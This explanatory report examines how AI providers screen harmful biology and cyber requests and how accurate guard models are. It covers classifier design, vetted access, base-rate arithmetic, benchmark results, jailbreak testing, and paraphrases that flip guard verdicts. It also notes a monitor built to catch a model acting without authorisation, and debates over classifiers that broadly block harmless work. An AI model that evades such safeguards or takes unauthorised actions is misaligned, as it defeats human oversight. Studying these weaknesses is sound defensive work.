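The biology classifier was still so broad that it blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026). Over several weeks, the team rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail. They asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier.

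| Kind of request | Examples | At launch | After August 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and education | Interpreting a lab result, understanding symptoms | Mostly fallback | Mostly answered by Fable 5 |
| Dual-use | Professional work in virology, toxicology or molecular design | Fallback | Fallback |
| Clearly harmful | Help with a biological weapon | Fallback | Fallback |

By then, the fallback model was Opus 5. In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. New rules can teach the classifier to distinguish a question about a blood test from one about weapons, whereas a higher threshold would also have let through more harmful texts.

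The announcement's main text gives no miss rate for harmful requests. Anthropic states only that it checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. The 85% drop in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests than the old one, because it counts all fallbacks, whether or not they were mistakes. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 40 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150. Fallbacks fall by 85% whether 38 or 20 of those 150 are for harmful requests, but the update lets through 2 harmful requests that the old classifier caught in the first case and 20 in the second.

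Anthropic also looks for misuse after the model has answered. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation immediately after responding. On Fable 5, with a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones. This comparison can't reveal harm that both missed. The method doesn't screen answers before delivery, but the team reports that since June it has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified.

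Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so the August rules may not be the current ones.

### How GPT-5.6 checks a conversation

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, 2026, in three versions: Sol, the most capable, Terra, and Luna, the cheapest. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), every conversation goes through a check with two stages:

1. A fast topic classifier determines whether the text concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it doesn't, the check ends there.
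2. A safety reasoner, a model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, compares the text with a detailed list of threats. It blocks the answer if the content falls into a high-risk category.

A student's question about how vaccines work would probably trigger the topic classifier because it is about biology. The reasoner should then find no match among the high-risk categories, and the student would get the answer without knowing about the second check. A request for help scaling up a restricted chemical process would also go to the reasoner, which should block the answer.

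A flag at the first stage leads only to further review, as in the cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built. OpenAI runs more than one topic classifier on Sol and Terra, and a flag from any of them sends the text to the reasoner. This should raise recall at the first stage, but it also sends the reasoner more harmless text.

Sol and Terra also have activation classifiers, which read the main model's activations like the probe in Anthropic's 2026 system. If the pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content. The answer then resumes unless the check finds something harmful, in which case it stops for good. A false alarm from the classifier therefore briefly delays the answer instead of ending it. OpenAI has to train and adjust these classifiers separately for each model because activation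 patterns differ between models.

When Sol's safeguards block a request in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user can choose to retry it on a less capable model. With Fable 5, the switch to a fallback model is automatic.

### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI tested its safeguards against novel biological threats. It developed four scenarios in which an expert might try to create such a threat, then used them to design six substitute tasks. Red-teamers, people who attack a system with its owner's permission, attempted the tasks. The system card reports an early recall of 93.5%, meaning that the safeguards caught that share of the red-teamers' key prompts. Because the test used a small set of deliberately difficult tasks about future dangers, the figure doesn't measure the share of harmful requests that OpenAI catches in live traffic.

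OpenAI reports broader results for the two-stage check. The test set combined borderline or probably high-risk cases from live traffic, conversations from the company's investigations and synthetic examples. The overall recall in the last column below is calculated as if the checks on requests and answers made mistakes independently.

| Subject | Recall on requests | Recall on answers | Overall recall | Overall recall if mistakes were independent |
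|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% | 98.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% | 94.9% |

For biology, the calculation is 1 − 0.123 × 0.103 ≈ 0.987. The comparison assumes that all three reported figures cover the same conversations and that "overall" means at least one of the checks caught the problem, which the system card doesn't state. If both assumptions hold, the two checks often miss the same conversations. In cybersecurity, adding the check on requests to the check on answers raises recall by less than one percentage point.

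OpenAI reports no false positive rate for this system. It says Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. "Potentially harmful" includes harmless work that looks suspicious, so the increase reflects both better detection and more false positives.

Attempts to defeat the whole system produced mixed results. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one it found succeeded on 83% of a set of cyber tasks with the safeguards off, 10% with the original safeguards, and none after OpenAI strengthened them against that attack. However, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the policy's exact wording, the reasoner's thinking and live classifier verdicts, which an ordinary attacker could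 not. OpenAI worked to fix the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The next section covers outside researchers' tests of GPT-5.6 on biology questions.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2

GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human guidance. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that, at launch, OpenAI let the model help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security problems but blocked advanced work such as creating exploits.

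OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the new safeguards build on those of GPT-5.6. The rules can now depend on the account, so the same question can be answered on one account and refused on another. For users it considers higher risk, OpenAI can make the model refuse most dual-use cyber requests it would normally allow, and its monitors take more context into account. An account's history may be good evidence of intent, but a user OpenAI wrongly classifies as higher risk will have many more legitimate requests refused.

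OpenAI also added a monitor that examines Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model itself is doing something unauthorised, even if the user asked for nothing harmful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before continuing. In software that connects directly to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warned that the checks could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

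OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was slightly more likely than Sol to refuse harmless biology questions, scoring 0.978 for avoiding such refusals compared with Sol's 0.989, but its safety score on the most severe biology requests was higher, at 0.998 compared with 0.943. OpenAI attributes these results to the model's training, so they don't measure the accuracy of the separate screening system.

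OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. A day later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* still listed blocking safeguards and monitoring among the company's main protections.

### Access for vetted users

A vaccine researcher and a terrorist could ask the same question about a virus. Both companies therefore relax the rules for some users after verifying their identity or work.

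| Programme | Who can join | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Project Glasswing | Selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | Access to Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards lifted |
| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | More permissive biology rules on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, part of its Daybreak programme | Verified individuals and organisations | More help with defensive security work |
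| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organisations | More help with dual-use biology |

OpenAI still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help, but a stolen verified account would be valuable to an attacker. Individual members of the cyber programme must turn on stronger account security to keep access to the most capable models.

The programmes can remove much of the friction. OpenAI reports that Daybreak Blue, one level of its cyber programme, raised the completion rate for finding, analysing and fixing software flaws to 100% for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. OpenAI restricts access to its stronger tools more tightly. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported in November that OpenAI would first offer GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of the damage it could do if misused. Its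 successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, followed in early December. The Chinese news report *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (凤凰网, 2026) said eligible customers could get early access, but OpenAI had not announced a general release date.

Verification helps people who can prove what they do. OpenAI's biology programme accepts organisations, so a student or an independent researcher may be unable to join. OpenAI is also restricting access to the cyber programme in places it considers high risk, which could exclude honest defenders who live there.

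### The dispute over broad blocking

Anthropic defends its broad classifiers mainly by arguing that the realistic alternative was a later release. It estimates that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. This estimate is plausible, since the August update came about two months after launch. But Anthropic chose both the launch date and how much work to do beforehand, so the delay was partly within its control.

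The company also argues that biology requests are unusually hard to sort into safe and dangerous ones. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Skilled attackers can present dangerous work as ordinary research like this. If a single successful attack could be catastrophic, accepting many mistaken blocks makes sense. But the same argument could justify almost any amount of blocking unless the provider also estimates how much danger each block prevents.

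OpenAI's argument for broad blocking conflicts with its argument for broad access. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders should use it before attackers catch up. Mistakenly blocking a security team wastes some of that opportunity. To address this, OpenAI lets verified defenders do more while it gradually relaxes its strict launch rules.

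Broad screening can also affect privacy. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and future models of similar capability, including traffic from business customers and from customers whose requests the classifiers never flag. It uses the data to find attacks that span many requests and to identify false positives, not to train new models.

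## How accurate screening is

In public tests, the best guard models recognise most harmful prompts, but they miss many more when the prompts are new or need specialist knowledge. On live traffic, even an accurate check can produce mostly false alarms, because so few requests are harmful.

### When harm is rare

Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. Its check has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. It catches 950 harmful requests, but it also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. Its precision is therefore:

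950 / (950 + 9,990) ≈ 9%

About ten of every eleven flags are mistakes. Small changes to the assumptions have very different effects:

| Harmful requests per million | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
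| 10 | 95% | 0.05% | 9 or 10 | 500 | 2% |

If r is the recall, f the false positive rate and π the share of requests that are harmful, then:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

When harm is rare, most flags are correct only if the false positive rate f is below about r × π. In the first row that limit is 0.095%, so a false positive rate of 1% is roughly ten times too high. Improving recall barely changes precision.

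This problem doesn't show up in most tests because they contain far more harmful text than live traffic does. If half the prompts in a test were harmful, the check in the first row would have a precision of 99% and an F1 of 97%. On the million requests, its F1 would be 16%. An F1 score from a test is therefore a poor predictor of what share of a live service's flags will be right.

False alarms matter more when a flag leads to a refusal than when it only sends the request to a second check. Refusals would leave 9,990 legitimate requests unanswered, while second checks would only use some extra computing power.

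### Guard models on the same prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten downloadable guard models on 1,445 prompts, 935 of them harmful. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of the prompts correctly, Allen AI's WildGuard-7B 82.8%, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 8B 81.0%. The other seven scored between 38.0% and 62.4%. Flagging every prompt as harmful would have scored 64.7%, higher than any of those seven.

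Most of the weaker models let too much harmful content through. Llama Guard 3 8B passed 97.3% of the harmless prompts but recognised only 21.8% of the harmful ones. Two models also sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses.

A larger comparison, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, August 2026), tested 18 guard models on 5,000 model-written answers as well as 1,993 prompts, in English and Chinese. The last row below is a calculated baseline.

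| Guard model | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-8B | 91.2% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 88.4% | 83.6% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.3% | 86.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 87.0% | 81.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.1% | 66.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 66.5% | 62.9% |
| Flagging everything | 73% | 62% |

The baseline is high because 57% of the prompts and 45% of the answers are unsafe. Llama Guard 3's score of 73.1% on prompts is no better than flagging them all. Answers were harder to judge than prompts for every model in the table, and the models rank differently on the two. Most of the 18 models did worst on a third kind of text, the reasoning that some models write before they answer, which matters for services that show this reasoning to users.

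The scores on prompts may also overstate how accurate the guard models are. All the unsafe prompts come from S-Eval, a safety benchmark, and all the safe ones come from real conversations in WildChat. A guard model could partly separate the two by style rather than by whether a request is dangerous.

Accuracy and F1 also don't show whether a check's mistakes are mostly false alarms or missed harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models on flagging harmful texts, using about 200 texts from each of seven benchmarks. Half of the texts were harmful. Google's Gemma-2-9B was right on 82.7% of them and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini on 84.7%. But Gemma wrongly flagged 27.2% of the harmless texts and missed 7.5% of the harmful ones, while gpt-4.1-mini wrongly flagged 5.7% and missed 24.9%. At those rates, Gemma would wrongly flag about 272,000 of the million requests in the earlier example,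 and gpt-4.1-mini about 57,000. The real numbers would probably be lower, because some of the benchmarks use harmless texts chosen to look dangerous.

Hu also tested four dedicated guard models on the same texts. The guard models raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models, but several missed more of the harms their documentation doesn't cover.

### Public prompts and new prompts

Young tested the models on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate overall, but its accuracy fell the most, from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

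Some of this gap comes from the mix of prompts. About 93% of the new prompts are harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones, so a model that tends to answer "safe" will score worse on the new set even if it recognises harm equally well in both. The last two columns below, calculated from Young's totals, correct for this. Their ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

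| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts recognised, public | Harmful prompts recognised, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

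The three strongest models detect a very different share of harmful prompts in the two sets, but Llama Guard 3 8B detects about a fifth in each.

Young suspects that some guard models saw the public prompts, or close relatives of them, during training, but says this can't be proved. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young wrote them with particular weaknesses in mind. With only 145 prompts, each accuracy figure could be off by about 8 percentage points, but that is far too little to explain a fall of 57 points.

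Controlling what a model is trained on gives a cleaner test of the effect of familiar data. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine datasets into a collection of 32,460 conversations. They trained existing guard models on conversations from seven of the datasets, then tested them on other conversations from those seven and on the two datasets left out of training.

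| Guard model after training | F1, familiar datasets | F1, held-back datasets | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, held-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 90.5% | 66.1% | 88.2% | 84.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.9% | 65.6% | 88.6% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.4% | 46.4% | 89.2% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.3% | 36.9% | 89.0% | 81.5% |

F1 fell much further than accuracy, partly because harmful texts are scarcer in the held-back datasets. The scores imply that they make up less than a quarter of those datasets but more than half of the familiar ones. Scarcity doesn't explain the whole fall, because the same calculation implies that Qwen3Guard-8B recognised at most about 35% of the harmful texts in the held-back datasets. Four guard models that scored almost the same on the familiar datasets therefore differed greatly on unfamiliar ones, and a buyer could not have used the familiar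 scores to choose between them.

Developers' own comparisons can give a model the same advantage. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, describes S-Eval as a key foundation of the model's training data. The 8-billion-parameter version has an F1 of 91.1% on answers from S-Eval, compared with 78.5% for Qwen3Guard-8B in strict mode. On answers from another benchmark, Aegis 2.0, it trails Qwen3Guard by 80.4% to 86.2%. It averages 82.8% over ten sets of prompts, compared with 79.4% for PolyGuard, but PolyGuard would lead by 87.2% to 86.7% without S-Eval and a test of excessive refusals. Doing well on the refusal test is a strength, but the advantage on S-Eval may not carry over to other material. TRACE takes all its unsafe prompts from S-Eval, so YuFeng-XGuard's scores there don't measure its performance on unfamiliar data either.

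### Disputed labels and definitions of harm

A test score measures agreement with the test's labels, and some of those labels are debatable. When Mo and colleagues asked three AI models from different companies to label their collection, all three agreed on only 20,133 conversations, or 62%, and people decided the labels for the rest. Agreement required the same verdict and the same categories of harm, so many of the disagreements were probably about the type of harm rather than whether there was any. The YuFeng-XGuard team found that relabelling its training data under one standard reversed some of the original verdicts. It removed some of these conflicting examples, about 10% of the data.

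If 5% of a test's labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score 95%, and a classifier that shared the labellers' mistakes could score higher. A lead of one or two points on such a test is therefore very weak evidence that one classifier is more accurate than another.

Even careful labellers can disagree if they use different definitions. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode and a loose mode, which draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places. *YuFeng-XGuard* reports these F1 scores on prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model:

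| Test | Loose mode | Strict mode |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| S-Eval | 72.7% | 86.6% |
| Aegis | 81.8% | 88.7% |

The strict mode scores 18 points lower on one test and 14 points higher on another, although the underlying model is the same. A provider comparing guard models therefore needs a test whose definition of harm matches its own policy. A high average across ten benchmarks combines ten definitions of harm, and the provider may not want to apply any of them.

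### Finance, medicine and law

Some harmful requests look harmless to people without the relevant training. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, so a question about concealing haircuts is about misleading investors. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard model for such cases and a test of 2,275 items, with 964 on finance, 771 on medicine and 540 on law.

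The team collected technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three AI models then labelled the prompts. Team members with banking experience checked the finance labels and agreed with almost all of them, but no doctors or lawyers checked the medical and legal labels. Some labels in the wider dataset are questionable. For example, one prompt about arbitrage betting is labelled harmful, although such betting isn't always illegal, according to the explanation attached to the label.

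| Check | F1 on prompts | F1 on answers |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| Microsoft's Azure moderation service | 14.1% | 2.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API | 0.3% | 0.6% |

The last three are general moderation services, which mostly look for content such as hate, violence and abuse. Their near-zero scores show that they are unsuitable for detecting fraud or dangerous medical advice, but they may still work well for the content they are meant to detect.

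ExpGuard's lead comes largely from training on data made in the same way as the test. Without the specialised examples in its training data, ExpGuard's F1 on prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, barely above WildGuard's. This is good evidence that specialised examples help with specialised prompts of the same kind, but weaker evidence that ExpGuard would recognise a harmful question written by a real banker or doctor.

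ExpGuard's lead on answers also depends on the threshold. At its normal setting, ExpGuard wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless answers, compared with 1.1% for WildGuard. When Choi and colleagues set both to a false positive rate of 1%, each caught 64.2% of harmful answers, so ExpGuard's 15-point lead in F1 disappeared. At the same rate on prompts, ExpGuard still caught more of the harmful ones, 86.2% compared with 67.0% for WildGuard.

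### Recall at the same false positive rate

Comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate is fairer than comparing F1, because no classifier can gain simply by flagging more. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set four guard models to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The study then measured their recall on 647 harmful requests and separated the requests that Gemma-4-31B, a chatbot model from Google, always refused from those it answered at least once in eight attempts. These are the results for directly worded requests:

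| Guard model | Recall, all 647 | Recall, 576 the chatbot refused | Recall, 71 the chatbot answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89% | 91% | 69% |
| WildGuard | 88% | 89% | 73% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 77% | 83% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74% | 78% | 39% |

The last column matters most for safety, because catching a request that the chatbot would refuse anyway prevents no harmful answer. All four guard models did worse there. With WildGuard in front of it, the chatbot would still answer about 19 of the 647 requests, or 3%. If the guard model and the chatbot failed independently, it would answer about 0.11 × 0.12, or 1.3%. This overlap in failures weakens the argument for layered defences, although WildGuard still removed nearly three-quarters of the dangerous cases. The exact percentages are uncertain because this group has only 71 requests, and they also depend on wording,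 which the next section covers.

The difficulty of keeping the false positive rate to 1% also depends on the harmless texts in the test. Karne used ordinary chatbot requests. Many benchmarks use harmless texts that resemble dangerous ones, and keeping false positives on those to 1% requires a much higher threshold. WildGuard's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 88% in Karne's test but averaged 44.6% over five public sets of prompts in Choi and colleagues' comparison, ranging from 4.6% to 91.0% on individual sets. A provider therefore has to measure the false positive rate on its own traffic before a published recall figure is of much use.

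Accepting many more false alarms can catch relatively few extra harmful requests. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested a guard model on unfamiliar kinds of bad behaviour by AI models. Its average recall was 33.7% at a false positive rate of 0.5%, 38.8% at 1% and 44.1% at 2%. In the earlier example of a million requests, moving from 0.5% to 2% would catch 104 more harmful requests and wrongly flag about 15,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 144 for each extra catch. A better detector could catch more without adding false alarms. Adding two measures of how unusual a text is raised recall from 38.8% to 44.8% at the same 1% false positive rate.

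### When an input check replaces a better refusal

Blocking a medical request that the chatbot would have handled well can make the service worse. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four input checks on 1,100 dangerous medical questions and 1,000 harmless ones from medical licensing exams.

| Input check | Dangerous questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked |
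|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1,085 (98.6%) | 74 (7.4%) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 1,063 (96.6%) | 38 (3.8%) |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 1,044 (94.9%) | 53 (5.3%) |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 506 (46.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |

The percentages here are calculated from the paper's counts, which don't always match its other figures. For example, the counts give ShieldGemma a false positive rate of 5.3%, but the paper's appendix lists 1.3%. The order of the first three checks is therefore uncertain, but the contrast with OpenAI's service is clear.

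These results differ sharply from Young's, where Llama Guard 3 1B recognised only 57.6% of harmful prompts and ShieldGemma-2B only 44.9%. The two tests use different prompts and instructions, so neither set of figures measures the guard models' accuracy in general.

The team also took the dangerous questions and had a language model grade each response users would receive. It graded them for unsafe content and for "safe helpfulness", which means giving useful guidance without harmful detail.

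| Chatbot model | Unsafe answers, no check | Unsafe answers, with Llama Guard | Safe helpfulness, no check | Safe helpfulness, with Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.6% | 0.1% | 96.2% | 1.3% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38.9% | 0.1% | 65.3% | 1.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 61.8% | 0.1% | 37.6% | 1.3% |

On its own, Llama 3.1 handled nearly all the questions well, often by declining the dangerous part and directing the user to safe help. Putting Llama Guard in front of it prevented about 17 unsafe answers but replaced more than a thousand good responses with a stock refusal. For OpenBioLLM, a medical model with weak safeguards, the same check prevented about 680 unsafe answers, a far better tradeoff.

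OpenAI's service blocked 506 of the dangerous questions, but the share of unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 stayed at 1.6%. The model would have handled essentially all of the blocked questions safely anyway, which illustrates Karne's point about wasted catches.

Helpfulness fell partly because Li and colleagues designed the system to give a stock refusal, which earns no points. A provider could write a better message that includes an emergency number or advice to contact a poison centre, which someone asking about an overdose may urgently need.

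### An outside test of GPT-5.6 on biology

Outsiders can also test a finished service as a whole, including parts other than its guard models. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI released it to a limited group in June 2026. Its test, BioTIER, contains harmless, dual-use and high-risk prompts about biology. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the system answered 99% of the harmless prompts but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best systems on this test refuse more than 90% of high-risk prompts.

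The result is much less favourable than OpenAI's own recall figure for biology, but the two aren't directly comparable because they are based on different prompts and OpenAI's policy may allow some requests that SecureBio considers high-risk. SecureBio's figure also combines refusals by the model with blocks by the classifiers, so it doesn't show which part failed. The summary doesn't give the number of prompts or a result for the dual-use ones, which are the hardest to judge. The test also came before GPT-5.6's general release in July, and OpenAI may have adjusted the safeguards in between.

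### What outsiders can and can't check

Independent researchers have mostly tested guard models that anyone can download. Young left out commercial filters because their terms of service restrict this kind of testing. Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's and Microsoft's general moderation services, but these are not the specialised classifiers that protect GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5. ExpGuard's developers measured its accuracy themselves. Alibaba did the same for YuFeng-XGuard, though the TRACE team also tested that model independently. Nearly all the figures for live traffic come from the providers.

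| Quantity | Who can measure it |
|---|---|
| Errors of a downloadable guard model on a fixed test | Anyone with the test |
| Refusals by a finished service on chosen prompts | Outside testers, if the provider permits it |
| Share of live traffic that a check flags | The provider |
| Share of live flags that are wrong | The provider, by reviewing flagged requests |
| Share of harmful live requests that a check misses | Nobody directly |

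The last two rows differ because harmful requests are rare. In the million-request example with a 1% false positive rate, reviewers could read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged requests and estimate the precision to within about 2 percentage points. Misses are much harder to find, because the check lets through only 50 harmful requests among about 989,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers would have to read nearly 20,000 unflagged requests on average to find one. To estimate live recall reliably, they would have to read hundreds of thousands and recognise every harmful one. Providers therefore estimate recall on test sets, and outsiders can't check how closely those sets resemble live traffic.

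Sometimes even the provider can't check whether a filter's decisions were right. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) explains that privacy promises and contracts may forbid staff from reading customers' messages, or require the service to delete them immediately, so the provider can see only what the filter decided.

The three Microsoft researchers ran three guard models on 13 datasets, most of which involve attacks on AI software, such as instructions hidden in documents. The guard models missed between 46% and 59% of the harmful texts and wrongly flagged 6% to 10% of the harmless ones. The researchers also tried using a second model to estimate whether each decision was correct. Granite Guardian's decisions were correct 58% of the time, so a second model that approved all of them would be right 58% of the time. GPT-5.4, given ten labelled examples from other datasets,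 judged the decisions correctly 84% of the time.

The method was less dependable for Qwen3Guard, where it beat the assumption that every decision was correct on only 6 to 8 of the 13 datasets, depending on the version. It also needs a second model that can read the messages. When Faulkner and colleagues gave the second model only a scrambled numerical fingerprint of each message, its judgements were 0.9 and 3.1 percentage points better than that assumption for two of the guard models and 0.5 points worse for the third.

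## How rewording changes the verdict

A classifier can give different verdicts on two texts that mean the same thing, an error called a label flip. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example from a guard model that scores answers for safety, with higher scores meaning safer. The model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a score of 0.98, but gave another polite refusal, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, a filter would deliver the first and block the second.

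### Why the score moves

A guard model learns from labelled examples, but ordinary training doesn't identify which part of a text earned the label. If the word "unsafe" appears mostly in harmful examples, the word alone may lower a safety score. This could have happened with the second refusal, although Pinneri and Louizos didn't test individual words. Relying on such surface cues may also be one reason guard models do worse on newly written prompts.

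Verdicts flip most easily for texts that score near the threshold. Most classifiers compute a raw score z and convert it to a number p between 0 and 1, where z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose a paraphrase lowers z by 1. A text that scored 0.55 drops to 0.31 and its verdict changes, while a text that scored 0.98 drops only to 0.95. The two refusals' raw scores differ by more than 4, so closeness to the threshold can't explain that flip.

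The user's request can also affect the score, even when developers instruct the guard model to judge only the answer. Pinneri and Louizos paired 19 reworded refusals with a range of requests and scored them with Llama Guard 3 8B. Every refusal averaged above 0.95, but 12 of the 19 scored below 0.1 with at least one request. A refusal with a high average score can therefore still fail severely on particular requests.

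### How often paraphrases flip a verdict

For their main test, Pinneri and Louizos used prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. They used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to answer the prompts, paraphrase the answers and check that each paraphrase kept the meaning. Six guard models then scored every version. The flip rate is the share of original answers for which at least one paraphrase scored on the opposite side of 0.5 from the original.

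| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% | 76.9% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% | 48.6% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% | 51.4% | 0.49% |

Rewording often flipped verdicts in the ambiguous band, as expected. It also flipped between a third and three-quarters of the confidently unsafe verdicts but fewer than 1% of the confidently safe ones, a surprising difference between the two confident bands.

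Pinneri and Louizos don't report how many answers fell into each band, but Granite Guardian 8B's confidently safe band must have held at least 1,500 or so, because a rate of 0.06% isn't possible with fewer. The confidently unsafe bands may have been tiny. Granite Guardian 2B's 35.71% fits 5 flips among 14 answers, and ShieldGemma 2B's 53.12% fits 17 among 32, though larger multiples would fit too. If there were only 14 answers, Granite Guardian 2B's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 61%.

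The bands might also differ because few answers are unsafe. When nearly all answers are harmless, many of the unsafe verdicts will be mistakes caused by particular words, and a paraphrase without those words brings the score back to normal.

Some flips may also be correct, because the paraphrase changed the meaning. In one published pair, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90, but only the second allows authorised people in. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs that the checking model accepted were close matches. A much stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the model then found only 6.5% of the true matches. Language models may also tone down offensive text when they rewrite it. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a separate check to reject translations that softened a harmful request.

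The flip rate also depends on the number of paraphrases. If each one has a 5% chance of changing the verdict, an answer with ten independent paraphrases has a 40% chance of at least one flip. The rates in the table are therefore much higher than the chance that a single rewording changes the verdict.

### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos, who work at Qualcomm, propose a remedy that needs no human labels. The guard model scores every paraphrase of an answer, and a formula turns the scores into one target, p̂. Training then moves each score p towards the target by minimising the average distance from it:

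L = (|p₁ − p̂| + |p₂ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|) / n

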